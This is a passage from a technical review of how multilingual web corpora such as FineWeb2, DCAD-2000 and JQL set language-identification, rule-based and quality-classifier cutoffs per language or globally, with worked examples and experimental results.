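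precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f).

Suppose 1 page in 10,000 is in the language, so x = 0.0001, and the classifier has recall r = 0.95 and false-positive rate f = 0.001. In a million pages, 100 are in the language, and the classifier finds 95 of them. It also mislabels about 1,000 of the other 999,900, so precision is 95 out of 1,095, or about 8.7%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 98% for a language that makes up 5% of the web.

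A stricter cutoff reduces false positives but also lowers F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Kargaran and colleagues tested this on FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. The average false-positive rate fell from 0.0043 with no cutoff to 0.0020 at 0.3 and 0.0014 at 0.5, while F1 fell from 0.916 to 0.898 and 0.886. They concluded that small languages need higher cutoffs, whereas FineWeb2's formula gives lower cutoffs to languages with low scores.

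Suppose a higher cutoff in the example reduces false positives to a third and lowers recall to 0.80. The corpus now has 80 correct pages and about 333 wrong ones. Precision rises to 19%, but the corpus has lost 15 correct pages and is still mostly in other languages. To reach 90% precision while keeping all 95 correct pages, the classifier could mislabel only about one page in 95,000.

The errors also tend to come from one closely related language. When Kargaran and colleagues tested GlotLID on equal numbers of sentences per language, 91% of the sentences it labelled Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, were Dzongkha. They then multiplied the number of Tibetan sentences by 100 to imitate a web where Tibetan is much more common, and the share fell to 9% with the same classifier and cutoff.

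Caswell and colleagues found the same problem in web data. They labelled a crawl of about 100 billion documents with a classifier whose median F1 was 96.8 on clean test data. For 17 of the languages, they then asked speakers of the language or a closely related one to check samples. In the median language, only 5.5% of the sentences were labelled correctly. Half of the "Oromo" corpus was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "essay" contains letter sequences that are very common in Oromo. Repeating such a sequence can raise the score, so a higher confidence cutoff may not remove these sentences.

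Newer classifiers have not solved this. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers label lines of web text in 109 languages. GlotLID's F1 averaged 68.6 on the 96 languages it covers, compared with 96.5 on the languages it covers in an updated FLORES set. The web result could be too high because the researchers used GlotLID and other classifiers to find the lines, so the data excludes text that all of them missed. It could also be too low for a whole-page filter, since the lines averaged only 215 characters and a page gives the classifier more text.

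### Wordlists and web addresses

Caswell and colleagues therefore added a check based on whole words. One version removed any sentence in which fewer than 20% of the words were in a dictionary of the language. This raised precision from 5% to 78% in Oromo but left it at 2% in Swiss German. A dictionary is little help when a language shares most of its vocabulary with a bigger one, so another version required at least one distinctive word, such as "wetin" in Nigerian Pidgin. In Guarani, this raised precision from 4% to 44%, compared with 12% for the dictionary check. The best setting differed by language, and small changes in recall sometimes changed precision greatly. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) applied dictionary checks throughout a crawl of more than 1,500 languages and used distinctive words for those whose corpora looked abnormal.

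FineWeb2 uses a simpler form of the distinctive-word check. Penedo and colleagues counted each word in GlotLID's training corpus and calculated its affinity to a language:

affinity = occurrences in that language / occurrences in all languages

A word that occurs 90 times in Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, and 10 times in all other languages combined has an affinity of 0.9. Words with an affinity above 0.85 go on the language's list, and a page passes if it contains at least one of them. The affinity threshold and the one-word minimum are the same for every language, so this fix to a per-language cutoff relies on global cutoffs.

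The researchers first used the lists to look for contamination, calculating the share of 10,000 random documents per language that contained no listed word. Most of the 1,900 languages had very little contamination by this measure, but about a third had more than 10%, and the researchers applied the filter only to those languages.

The word lists were too short for some languages. Nigerian Pidgin shares so many words with English that few of its words reach an affinity of 0.85, so the filter removed genuine Pidgin pages. The researchers therefore kept a page that failed the word check if its web address contained a term connected with the language. For Nigerian Pidgin, the terms were "pcm" (its language code), "pidgin", "naija", ".ng", "nigerianpidgin", "nigeria" and "nigerian". This keeps pages from the BBC's Pidgin service, for example. It presumably also readmits some English pages, since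 most Nigerian ".ng" sites are probably in English.

### When the reference text is wrong

An early version of the pipeline assigned 2 terabytes of text to Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers and little presence on the web. This was more text than all the German in the finished corpus. The researchers looked at the documents and found that most were in English or German.

The English pages labelled as Dagbani had passed both the identification step and a rule-based filter that requires two of the language's most common words. The second filter failed because its word list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied many English articles to translate later, so the list included common English words. Developers often train language classifiers on Wikipedia too, which may be why the classifier mislabelled the pages. A word filter gives little protection if its list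 comes from the same faulty text as the classifier's training data.

Penedo and colleagues cleaned the Wikipedias by removing notes and references, articles in an unexpected script, and articles that their classifier rated as English with more than 70% confidence. With a new word list made from the cleaned text, the filter removed over 99% of the supposed Dagbani data without any change to the confidence cutoff.

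### What native speakers found

Penedo and colleagues checked the wordlist step, including the rescue by web address, by asking native speakers to label 2,000 random documents in each of three languages. The counts in the last column are calculated from their published percentages.

| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 2.10% | 27.21% | 40 of 42 |
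| Bavarian | 69.45% | 94.90% | 1,358 of 1,389 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.75% | 4.14% | 31 of 35 |

For Bavarian, the step removed most of the documents in other languages and few of the Bavarian ones. For Gilaki, it multiplied precision by 13, but nearly three-quarters of the remaining documents were in another language. The recall figures for Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic are based on only 42 and 35 correct documents, respectively. They also count only pages that the classifier had labelled correctly, so they omit Gilaki pages that it had labelled Persian before the audit.

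For Moroccan Arabic, the filter kept about 750 of the 2,000 documents, but only 31 of those were in Moroccan Arabic. The researchers blame the classifier's training data, which represents the language poorly. The wordlist came from the same data, so it had the same weakness. They could require a larger share of each document's words to be on the list, but that share would need tuning by hand, and the filter might reject more documents that really are in Moroccan Arabic.

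Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that more than half of their annotators' disagreements over how to label a line were about which kind of Arabic it was. Writers also mix Standard Arabic with their own variety, sometimes within a sentence. For such pages, a developer has to decide what counts as Moroccan Arabic before judging whether a cutoff is right.

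## Adapting rule-based filters to each language

Pages that pass language identification still have to pass the rule-based filters. Researchers chose most of these filters' limits by studying English, so a limit that removes junk in English can also remove good pages in a language with different words or punctuation.

### Where English limits go wrong

Many pipelines borrow rules that DeepMind wrote for its language model Gopher. One of them rejects a page if its average word length is below 3 characters or above 10. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so almost every Chinese page fails, however well written. German joins nouns into long compounds, such as the 19-letter "Krankenversicherung" ("health insurance"), so a page full of them comes closer to the upper limit.

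In *Dolma* (2024), a single rule that removes English paragraphs without closing punctuation produced better models than all the Gopher rules together. Thai sentences do not normally end with a full stop, so the same rule would remove most good Thai text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested a rule that removes pages where fewer than 12% of lines end in punctuation, which removed 10.1% of English tokens. Exempting pages with no closing punctuation reduced this to 5.8%, and benchmark accuracy fell only from 42.85% to 42.72%. That exemption would let many Thai pages through without a separate cutoff for Thai, and with almost no loss of English accuracy.

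Counting words is difficult in languages such as Chinese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words. A program has to decide where each word ends. Penedo and colleagues collected such programs for FineWeb2, and where a language had none, they used one from a related language, such as the Italian program for Sicilian and Neapolitan. A program that cuts text into smaller pieces produces shorter words and higher word counts. It also makes pages look more repetitive, because short pieces recur more often by chance. A per-language cutoff compensates for some of this error if the developer uses the same program to set the cutoff and to filter the pages.

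*Mangosteen* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) adapted an English pipeline to Thai by hand. In a sample of 200,000 pages, 50,712 failed only the rule on the share of words containing a letter, and the team changed that rule to count Thai letters. They also raised the minimum length from 50 words to 200, after finding that shorter pages were mostly of low quality or came from pornographic and gambling sites. Judging by their word counts, the new minimum removes roughly 40% of the sample, up from roughly 9%. A Thai language model also predicted the remaining text better under a stricter minimum, but this is weak evidence, because short pages give a model less context and are harder to predict even when they are good.

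*Latxa* (2024) similarly resets the limits on document length and word length for Basque, based on the distributions in its own data. FineWeb2 replaces this manual adjustment with a formula.

### Five ways to set a limit

Penedo and colleagues started from the cutoffs in the English FineWeb and compared five ways of setting the cutoff for another language. In an invented example, a rule rejects English pages when a statistic, such as the share of repeated text, exceeds 0.20. The statistic has a mean of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a median of 0.09 in English, and a mean of 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.06 and a median of 0.15 in language L. The last column assumes that L's values roughly follow a bell curve.

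| Method | How it sets the limit for L | Limit | Share of L removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Leaves the English limit unchanged | 0.20 | 25% |
| MeanStd | Same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English | 0.28 | 2% |
| Quantile | Removes the same share as the English limit removes in English | about 0.28 | 2% |
| 10Tail | Removes exactly 10% | about 0.24 | 10% |
| MedianRatio | Multiplies the English limit by the ratio of L's median to the English median | 0.33 | 0.2% |

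The English limit is two standard deviations above the English mean, because (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 2. MeanStd therefore puts L's limit at 0.16 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.28. MedianRatio gives 0.20 × 0.15 / 0.09 = 0.33. This method ignores the spread of the values and fails when a median is zero. If more than half of L's pages had no repeated text, L's limit would be zero and the filter would remove every page with any repetition.

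As with classifier scores, we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether L's average is higher because of its grammar or because its web pages contain more spam. Computing the statistics on cleaner text can help with this, so Penedo and colleagues tried each method on both Common Crawl pages and Wikipedia. For languages without a Wikipedia, they used the text collection behind the GlotLID classifier.

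The choice of reference text changes what a method holds equal across languages. On Common Crawl, 10Tail is an ordinary quantile cutoff, as in CulturaX. On Wikipedia, it sets each limit so that 10% of Wikipedia articles would fail, but the share of web pages that fail can be much larger and differ by language. One group of filters set this way removed 40% of web documents on average. This is closer to an anchored cutoff, with Wikipedia as the anchor. It works only if the Wikipedia editions are about equally good, and some are not. The Dagbani edition, for example, contains untranslated English articles.

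### What 207 models showed

Penedo and colleagues divided the adjustable rules into three groups:

- **FineWeb quality:** the share of lines without closing punctuation, and the number of lines relative to words.
- **Gopher quality:** the minimum and maximum average word length, and the share of words without letters.
- **Gopher repetition:** the share of duplicate lines, and the share of text in repeated phrases of two to ten words.

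They excluded any method for a group if one of its filters would remove more than 75% of some language's data, or if it would remove nothing. This left 23 options, counting "no filtering" once in each group. They trained one model for each option in each of the nine test languages, for a total of 207 models. Each model had 1.46 billion parameters and was trained on 29 billion tokens. The table gives each option's average rank across the nine languages, where a lower rank is better.

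| Method and reference text | FineWeb quality | Gopher quality | Gopher repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 7.00 | 6.33 | 6.22 |
| English values | excluded | excluded | 4.22 |
| MeanStd, Common Crawl | 5.22 | excluded | 2.22 |
| Quantile, Common Crawl | 4.33 | 4.56 | 4.11 |
| 10Tail, Common Crawl | excluded | 5.22 | 3.33 |
| MedianRatio, Common Crawl | 4.00 | 3.89 | excluded |
| MeanStd, Wikipedia | 5.00 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
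| Quantile, Wikipedia | 3.56 | 3.22 | 4.00 |
| 10Tail, Wikipedia | 3.00 | 4.44 | excluded |
| MedianRatio, Wikipedia | 3.89 | 4.22 | excluded |

FineWeb2 uses the best-ranked method for each group of filters: 10Tail on Wikipedia for FineWeb quality, Quantile on Wikipedia for Gopher quality, and MeanStd on Common Crawl for repetition. These groups remove an average of 40%, 47% and 26% of the data respectively, and many pages probably fail more than one.

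The experiment compares English values with adapted ones only for the repetition filters, where English values did better than no filtering but worse than MeanStd. They were excluded from the other two filter groups, which shows that they cannot work for all nine languages, probably because of Chinese word lengths and Thai line endings. They might still have worked well in French, but the experiment did not test this.

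With only nine languages, the average ranks are uncertain. If eight options were equally good and ranked randomly in each language, the difference between two average ranks would have a standard deviation of about 1.2. The top-ranked methods lead "no filtering" by 4.0 ranks in FineWeb quality and 3.1 in Gopher quality, so filtering very likely helps. They lead the runners-up by only 0.6 and 0.7, which could easily be chance. For repetition, MeanStd leads the English values by 2.0, about twice the standard deviation for seven options. This is fair evidence for adapting the limits, but somewhat weaker than it looks because MeanStd was the best of several methods tried.

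Ranks also don't show the size of a gain, since an option that wins by 0.1 points gets the same rank as one that wins by three. In longer runs on 350 billion tokens, the finished set of rules raised the overall score by 0.9 points in Thai, 1.4 in Turkish, 1.6 in Chinese and 2.2 in Russian, but reading comprehension fell from 17.0 to 16.2 in Thai and from 17.8 to 15.5 in Turkish. These runs compare the rules with no rules, so they do not show how much of the gain came from adapting the limits. *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, which used the same model size and training length as the 207 models, leaves open whether such findings hold for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

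Testing filters with existing language models takes less compute than training new models for each filter. For *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, researchers measured how well four existing models predicted the pages that each filter removed. An English-only model predicted the Portuguese worst but ranked the filtering stages in the same order as the other three. This suggests that the measure partly reflects features of text not specific to Portuguese, so it may not be a good test of whether a cutoff suits the language.

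### Limits that stayed global

Besides requiring 50 to 100,000 words and two of the language's most common words, FineWeb2 applies four more limits unchanged in every language. To pass, a page must have:

- no more than one symbol for every ten words
- no more than 90% of its lines starting with a bullet point
- no more than 30% of its lines ending in an ellipsis
- no more than 10% of its characters in duplicate lines.

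The team behind Hugging Face's *FineWeb 2* changed the limit on duplicate lines, which was 1% in English, for all languages at once, according to the project's code page. The team also dropped a rule against short lines and the rules on repeated paragraphs, because the text extractor does not preserve paragraphs. They left out the rules from C4, an older English corpus, because these seemed to lower scores in the multilingual setting. C4's rules include the closing-punctuation rule that worked well in Dolma.

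The 50-word minimum is the most doubtful of these limits. The Swahili word "nitakupenda" means "I will love you", so a Swahili page can hold the same content as an English one in far fewer words. *DCAD-2000* reports that in a single Common Crawl snapshot, the average page had as many as 4,000 words in some languages and only 50 to 100 in others. Where the average is that low, a 50-word minimum could remove a large share of the good pages. For Thai, by contrast, specialists thought 50 words was far too lenient. Penedo and colleagues did not vary this limit by language, so FineWeb2's experiments cannot show whether separate minimums would work better.

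### How FineWeb2 compares with other corpora

Models trained on FineWeb2 outperformed those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. Penedo and colleagues had used nine of these languages to design the pipeline, and they used the other five to test whether it works for languages it wasn't designed on. For those five, they trained each model on 100 billion tokens.

| Language | FineWeb2 | CulturaX | HPLT2 | Unfiltered Common Crawl |
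|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.0 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Indonesian | 20.3 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Italian | 18.6 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Japanese | 21.8 | 18.0 | 13.6 | 16.1 |
| Vietnamese | 21.1 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 17.1 |

FineWeb2 has the highest total score in three of the five languages, and its deficit in German is too small to matter. The ranking varies somewhat by task. In Vietnamese, FineWeb2 leads in common-sense reasoning and language understanding but trails HPLT2 in reading comprehension (15.8 against 18.5) and general knowledge (9.2 against 10.6).

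These results support the pipeline as a whole, but they are not evidence that per-language cutoffs beat global ones. CulturaX sets its limits from each language's percentiles, and HPLT2 inspired the MedianRatio method, so both comparison datasets also adapt their filtering to each language. A direct test would filter the same pages once with English limits and once with adapted ones. In the FineWeb2 study, only the repetition experiment does this.

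The hand-tuned corpora that beat FineWeb2 in some languages also differ from it in more than their cutoffs.

For a closer comparison, Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues applied their Thai pipeline to FineWeb2's finished Thai data. The pipeline cut the data from 35.9 million documents to 17.1 million, mostly through the quality rules. They trained a small model of 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from each version. The average on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, rose from 11.3 to 15.7, while the average on a Thai benchmark fell from 2.55 to 2.49.

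The SEA-HELM gain may be noise. When the same team cleaned raw Common Crawl data, deduplication lowered the score from 17.6 to 12.3, and a content filter that removed only about 3% of the remaining documents raised it to 17.8. The experiment suggests that a developer can discard half of FineWeb2's Thai pages without much harm to a small model, but it does not show that the hand-set limits removed the right half.

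### Cleaning as anomaly detection

*DCAD-2000* replaces the separate limits with a single judgement of how unusual a document is. The researchers compute eight statistics for each document: its word count, character repetition, word repetition, language-identification confidence and perplexity, and its shares of special characters, common words and offensive words. They rescale each one by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

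An algorithm called Isolation Forest then builds many random trees. Each tree picks a statistic at random, splits the documents at a random value, and keeps splitting the resulting groups. An unusual document ends up alone after only a few splits. If h is the average number of splits that a document needs, its anomaly score is

anomaly score = 2^(−h / c(n)),

where c(n) is the average number expected for a tree built from n documents. For 256 documents, c(n) is about 10.2. A document that takes 10.2 splits to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 splits scores about 0.71. The filter removes documents at or above a cutoff.

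This method can catch a page that is slightly odd in several ways but would pass every individual limit. It still requires a cutoff, and the researchers kept the algorithm's default setting. The result depends on which documents are used to build the trees. The paper's plots show a Chinese corpus on its own, which suggests the researchers cleaned each language separately. If they had pooled the languages, ordinary pages in a small language could have looked anomalous just because they differed from English or Russian ones.

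To test the method, the researchers continued training three existing models, with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on data cleaned in different ways. They report accuracy about 5–20% higher than with unfiltered data, and 3–10% higher than with fixed thresholds from the software behind ROOTS. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 0.11 with unfiltered data to 0.35 in French, and from 0.12 to 0.32 in Chinese. These gains are surprisingly large, given that the method removed only 7.69% of the documents overall. FineWeb2's rules removed much more and gained less than four points in every language reported, but the figures are not directly comparable because those models were trained from scratch.

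Models trained on DCAD-2000 also outperformed models trained on FineWeb2. In the languages with the least text, the 32-billion-parameter model identified a text's topic correctly 26.4% of the time with DCAD-2000 and 17.2% with FineWeb2. But FineWeb2 supplied almost half of DCAD-2000's documents, and the rest included newer web pages and text from other collections, so either the extra data or the cleaning could explain the difference. The researchers did not compare their method with FineWeb2's adapted limits on the same unfiltered pages.

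A more basic problem is that being unusual is an unreliable sign that a document is bad. If only 4% of the documents labelled Moroccan Arabic are really in that language, the genuine ones are likely to stand out. After cleaning, DCAD-2000 still contains 3.9 million documents labelled as cuneiform, 1.1 million as Egyptian hieroglyphs and 1.4 million as Linear A, an undeciphered Bronze Age script. Nearly all of these must be garbled or mislabelled files. The method removed only about 15% of the documents under these labels, presumably because most of the junk under each label looks much like the rest.

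## Setting cutoffs on learned quality scores

A page of fluent, well-punctuated advertising can pass every rule-based filter. Developers use quality classifiers to catch such pages, because a classifier can score the content, for example by how useful it would be in a classroom. A global cutoff on these scores treats languages alike only if a score of 3 means the same in Irish as in English. A per-language cutoff doesn't require scores to be comparable across languages, but the developer still has to decide how much of each language to keep.

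### One set of ratings in 35 languages

The filtering system JQL ("Judging Quality across Languages") relies on 511 English documents that people rated for educational value. Ali and colleagues chose them from documents that a language model had scored from 0 to 5, taking 100 for each score from 0 to 4 and the only 11 available with a score of 5. Fifteen people from their lab, mostly computer scientists, then rated the documents on the same scale, with three people rating each one. For 78.5% of the documents, a majority of the three gave the same rating.

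The human raters were much stricter than the model, giving a 4 or 5 to only 15 pages, compared with the model's 111. The set therefore has many poor and middling pages but very few near a strict cutoff, where a developer would need them most.

The researchers machine-translated the pages into 35 European languages and gave each translation the rating of its original. To choose language models as judges, they had twelve models score the pages in every language, with instructions in English. Google's Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 across the 35 languages, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

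Gemma's scores were also far too high. It gave a score of 3 or more to 69% of the English pages that people had rated 1. A Mistral model did so for only 20%, although it ranked pages almost as well (0.68). With a cutoff of 3, whether a page was kept would depend more on the choice of judge than on most differences between pages.

Large models are too slow to score billions of pages, so Ali and colleagues trained small networks to imitate them. Gemma, Mistral and Llama scored up to 500,000 FineWeb2 pages in each language, 14 million in all. An embedding model converted each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and is ideally similar for translations of the same text. Each small network learned to predict one large model's scores from those numbers. The small networks' rank correlations with the human ratings averaged 0.72 to 0.75, slightly higher than the large models'.

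### Weaker rankings in Irish, Maltese and Basque

Ali and colleagues trained networks on one language at a time and tested each on all the others to see how well quality judgements transfer between languages. The networks did noticeably worse in three languages with few or no close relatives in the set. The table gives the rank correlations for networks that imitate Gemma, with French for comparison.

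| Test language | Network trained on the same language | Networks trained on one other language |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 0.66 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Maltese | 0.70 | 0.46–0.64 |
| Basque | 0.73 | 0.62–0.70 |
| French | 0.72 | 0.63–0.76 |

A network trained on Portuguese ranked French pages better than one trained on French. No network trained on another language was nearly as good a substitute for one trained on Irish.

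Ali and colleagues think the embedding model was trained on too little text in these three languages. Their figures support this for Irish. The three large judges reached correlations of 0.67 to 0.69 on the same Irish translations, so the translations were clear enough to rank. Using up to 8,192 tokens of a page, instead of the 512 used by earlier classifiers, also raised the networks' correlation by about 0.07 on average and by up to 0.12 in languages such as Irish and Maltese.

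Neither kind of cutoff can correct a poor ranking of pages within a language. If a classifier scores every Irish page one point too low, a per-language cutoff that keeps the top 10% still selects the same pages. But if the classifier puts Irish pages in the wrong order, the top 10% will contain many of the wrong pages. Keeping a larger share would lose fewer good pages but let in more bad ones.

Rank correlations cannot show whether the networks give equally good text higher scores in some languages than in others. Measuring this offset would take little work, because Ali and colleagues released the translations, the human ratings and the trained networks. Among web pages that pass FineWeb2's rules, those in Lithuanian have a clearly higher average score than those in the other languages examined. A global cutoff would favour Lithuanian, whether its pages are better or the networks only score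 them higher.

### English scores transferred through translation

Sabolčec and colleagues trained a network on the scores English classifiers gave to translated pages, with the aim of putting all languages on a common scale from the start. If this works perfectly, a Thai page gets the score it would have received had its author written it in English.

The translation has to preserve bad writing, because tidying up clumsy pages would raise their scores. The researchers instructed the translation model, Qwen3-32B, to keep each page's style, formatting and mistakes. It translated about 5 million pages in roughly 750 GPU hours, and the researchers added about a million English pages to the training set. They did this for two English classifiers: FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value, and DCLM, which estimates the probability that a page is instruction-like text rather than ordinary web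 text.

The opposite approach is to translate scored English pages into the other languages. Every language would then have the same texts and target scores, which would help put the languages on a common scale, but the classifier would learn only from English topics in translated prose. Sabolčec and colleagues translated into English to keep the variety of the multilingual web, and because the models they tried translated better in that direction.

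MuRating, which Chen and colleagues published in 2026, also relies on quality judgements made for English. According to Sabolčec and colleagues, it combines the scores of several English classifiers and uses machine translation to train one classifier for 17 languages, which then selects the training data. Combining classifiers should make the result depend less on any one classifier's criteria. MuRating's code, classifier and data are not public, so Sabolčec and colleagues could not compare it with their own method.

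### Lower scores in unseen languages

A shared scale is most doubtful in languages that were missing from the classifier's training data. To test this, Sabolčec and colleagues had a language model write encyclopedia-like articles in eight languages and compared the articles' scores with those of ordinary web pages. They repeated the comparison with classifiers trained on English plus 5 to 100 other languages.

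Scores were consistent across the languages in the training set. They were lower in unseen languages, but the articles still scored above the web pages, even in Basque, which has no known relatives. Results improved as the researchers added training languages.

The lower scores look like a score offset. Two classifiers score the same articles differently when only one has trained on the language, and differences in article quality cannot explain that change. Quality could still partly explain differences between languages, because a language model may write worse articles in some languages than in others. The offset may come from training the network to minimise its average absolute error, which favours predictions near the median training score when the network is uncertain. Most web pages have little educational value, so those predictions would be low.

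Suppose, as an invented example, that a quality classifier gives encyclopedia articles an average score of 3.5 and web pages 1.2 in languages in its training data, but 2.3 and 0.6 in a language it wasn't trained on. A global cutoff of 3 would keep most of the articles in the training languages and hardly any in the other language, even though the classifier separates good text from ordinary text in both. Keeping the top 10% of each language would retain the best articles in both. Scores in the untrained language are 1.2 points lower for articles but only 0.6 lower for web pages, so a developer who measured the difference on web pages and lowered that language's cutoff to 2.4 would still lose many of its articles.

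Sabolčec and colleagues trained their classifier on English and the hundred largest language-script pairs in FineWeb2, leaving out more than 1,700 others. A global cutoff would mostly harm these omitted pairs, which already have the least text. For a sample of them, the researchers compared the classifier's scores with those of three language model judges. The correlations were positive except for one judge in Asháninka, an Indigenous language of Peru, and another in Hote, spoken in Papua New Guinea. This is weaker evidence than the JQL tests, because no person rated the pages and the models may handle these languages poorly.

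A quantile cutoff can select the wrong pages if the language labels are unreliable. Nearly three-quarters of the documents left in FineWeb2's Gilaki sample were in another language. If many are in Persian, which the classifier has seen, they could score higher than equally good pages in Gilaki, which it probably has not seen. Keeping the top 10% of pages labelled Gilaki might then produce a corpus almost entirely in Persian. This is an inference, but a Gilaki speaker could check it by reading a few dozen of the selected pages.

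### One classifier for each language

Messmer and colleagues created FineWeb2-HQ by filtering FineWeb2 with 20 classifiers, which they trained separately, so the scores don't share a scale. Each classifier learned to distinguish up to 80,000 good examples from the same number of random FineWeb2 pages. The good examples included exam questions, conversations with AI assistants, and instructions paired with answers. A page's score, between 0 and 1, measures how much it resembles the good examples.

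A French score of 0.6 and a Danish score of 0.6 are not comparable, because they come from two classifiers trained on different examples. The researchers kept each language's training examples separate so that one language's biases would not affect another's data. The supply of usable examples also varied. From the largest source, an AI-generated collection, the researchers discarded the 37.1% of Arabic samples that contained unreadable characters. A global cutoff on these scores would be arbitrary, so a quantile cutoff suits them.

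Separate classifiers need good examples in every language. Messmer and colleagues stopped at 20 languages for a different reason. The number of documents falls quickly beyond the largest languages, and strict filtering would leave too few to train on.

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* tests whether a classifier needs examples in the target language. The researchers scored the same French pages with classifiers trained on French, on Romance languages and on Nordic languages. The cutoff for the top 10% of pages was 0.045 with the French classifier, 0.048 with the Romance one and 0.027 with the Nordic one. All three cutoffs are low because most web pages look nothing like the high-quality examples the classifiers were trained on. Since only French pages were scored, the differences show how much a score depends on the classifier, but not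 that any one classifier treats languages differently.

The Romance and Nordic classifiers ranked the French pages much as the French classifier did, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.88. A Romance classifier trained without French reached only 0.71, which the researchers attribute to patterns learned from closely related languages. But the drop may have little to do with leaving out French, because that classifier also learned from a larger and different set of good examples, while the other two used the same kind as the French classifier.

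A model trained on French pages chosen by the Nordic classifier had a higher average accuracy than one trained on pages chosen by the French classifier. A multilingual classifier also did better than a single-language one in Spanish and Chinese. Average accuracy in Spanish was 36.4% without a quality filter, 37.5% with a Spanish classifier and 38.6% with a multilingual one. The corresponding figures for Chinese were 40.2%, 41.9% and 42.4%. The researchers could not tell whether the classifiers had learned something general about good writing or only recognised formatting that the good examples share across languages. Either way, a developer can use one classifier for many languages if the cutoff depends only on rank.

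### How much JQL keeps

Ali and colleagues tested two cutoffs on FineWeb2 data that had not yet gone through its rule-based filters. A page had to rank above the 60th percentile on all three of their networks, or above the 70th in the stricter version. For each of 13 languages, they trained 2-billion-parameter models on that language alone and compared them with models trained on the rule-filtered FineWeb2.

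| Change compared with FineWeb2 | 0.6 percentile | 0.7 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept | 4.8% more | 15.8% fewer |
| Benchmark result averaged over training | 4.27% higher | 6.70% higher |
| Benchmark result at the end of training | 4.6% higher | 7.2% higher |

These are relative changes in the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. If FineWeb2's models gave the correct answer a probability of 10% on average, a gain of 6.70% would raise it to 10.67%. The improvement is modest, but at 0.6 it comes with slightly more text, so the classifiers must be choosing better pages than the rules do.

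The stricter cutoff, 0.7, gave the better models, and the researchers tried nothing stricter, so the best cutoff may be higher. Their training budget also favours strict cutoffs, because each model trained on at most 27 billion tokens, and a language with plenty of text can easily supply that many from its best pages. A longer run would use up those pages, making the extra text that a 0.6 cutoff keeps more valuable.

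The effect on corpus size varied widely by language:

| Language | Tokens kept at 0.6, compared with FineWeb2 | Tokens kept at 0.7, compared with FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | +14.8% | −9.1% |
| Bulgarian | +9.9% | −8.3% |
| Spanish | +9.2% | −14.0% |
| French | +9.0% | −15.1% |
| Hungarian | +1.8% | −16.6% |
| German | −1.9% | −21.0% |
| Finnish | −12.9% | −28.7% |

Models improved in most of the 13 languages. In Lithuanian and Ukrainian they did about as well as with FineWeb2, while the filter kept up to 23% and 33% more tokens, respectively. Ali and colleagues also applied the 0.7 cutoff to three languages that their networks had not trained on. Models improved in all three, but the filter kept 2% more tokens than FineWeb2 in Arabic and 40% fewer in Thai. These differences vary partly because FineWeb2's rules remove a different share of each language.

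Requiring three networks to agree may add to the variation. At the 0.7 percentile, each network accepts 30% of the pages. If all three ranked the pages identically, 30% would pass, and if their rankings were unrelated, only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would. The real share lies between these values and is lower in languages where the networks disagree more. A developer who uses several classifiers should therefore set the cutoff from the share that passes all of them. In a test on Spanish, requiring agreement produced better training data than either of two networks used alone, so it seems worthwhile.

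### Were JQL's percentiles per-language?

The JQL results are evidence for per-language cutoffs only if Ali and colleagues computed the percentiles within each language, which their paper leaves unclear. *JQL* describes the percentiles as "computed per regression head", meaning once for each of the three small networks that all languages share. Taken literally, this describes a single percentile over pages pooled from all languages, which would be a global cutoff. But each test model used one language, so the team could equally have filtered each language separately. The project's web page mentions only "quantile thresholds".

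Raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 removed between 17% and 22% of the remaining tokens in each of the seven languages in the table. Per-language percentiles should produce similar losses like these, whereas a pooled percentile should remove a larger share from languages with low scores, because the cutoff falls further into the thin upper end of their distribution. The figures therefore fit per-language percentiles slightly better, but they don't establish which was used, because a pooled percentile would also produce similar losses if the languages had similar scores.

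Even pooled percentiles would correct for the different scales of the three networks, but they would leave any offset between languages in place.

### The cost of repeating text

A strict cutoff leaves less text, and a model with a fixed training budget then has to read that text more often. If a language has N tokens, the filter keeps a share r of them, and the model trains on T tokens of that language, then

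number of passes = T / (r × N).

For a training budget of 100 billion tokens, keeping 10% of a language with 1,000 billion tokens supplies enough data without repetition. If the language has only 100 billion tokens, the model would have to read the kept 10% ten times. To allow at most k passes, a developer needs to keep a fraction r of at least T / (k × N), where T is the training budget and N is the number of tokens available in the language. Smaller languages therefore need looser cutoffs if T stays the same.

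The retention tests in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* fit this pattern. Each model trained on 103 billion tokens of a single language. Arabic did best, by a small margin, with 56% of the pages kept. By this arithmetic, that requires slightly less than two passes over the data, compared with five at 20% and ten at 10%. The French and Spanish models saw each token at most twice, so repetition can hardly explain why they mostly did better with 15% of the pages than with 10%. A greater variety of pages is a more likely reason.

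The Arabic result doesn't transfer directly to a multilingual model. If each language's share of the training budget matches its share of the original corpus, the number of passes at a given r is the same in every language. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the original shares in this way, so keeping 10% of every language did not cause text in small languages to be repeated more than text in large ones. If a developer gives a small language more training than its share, the number of passes rises and a looser cutoff for that language makes sense.

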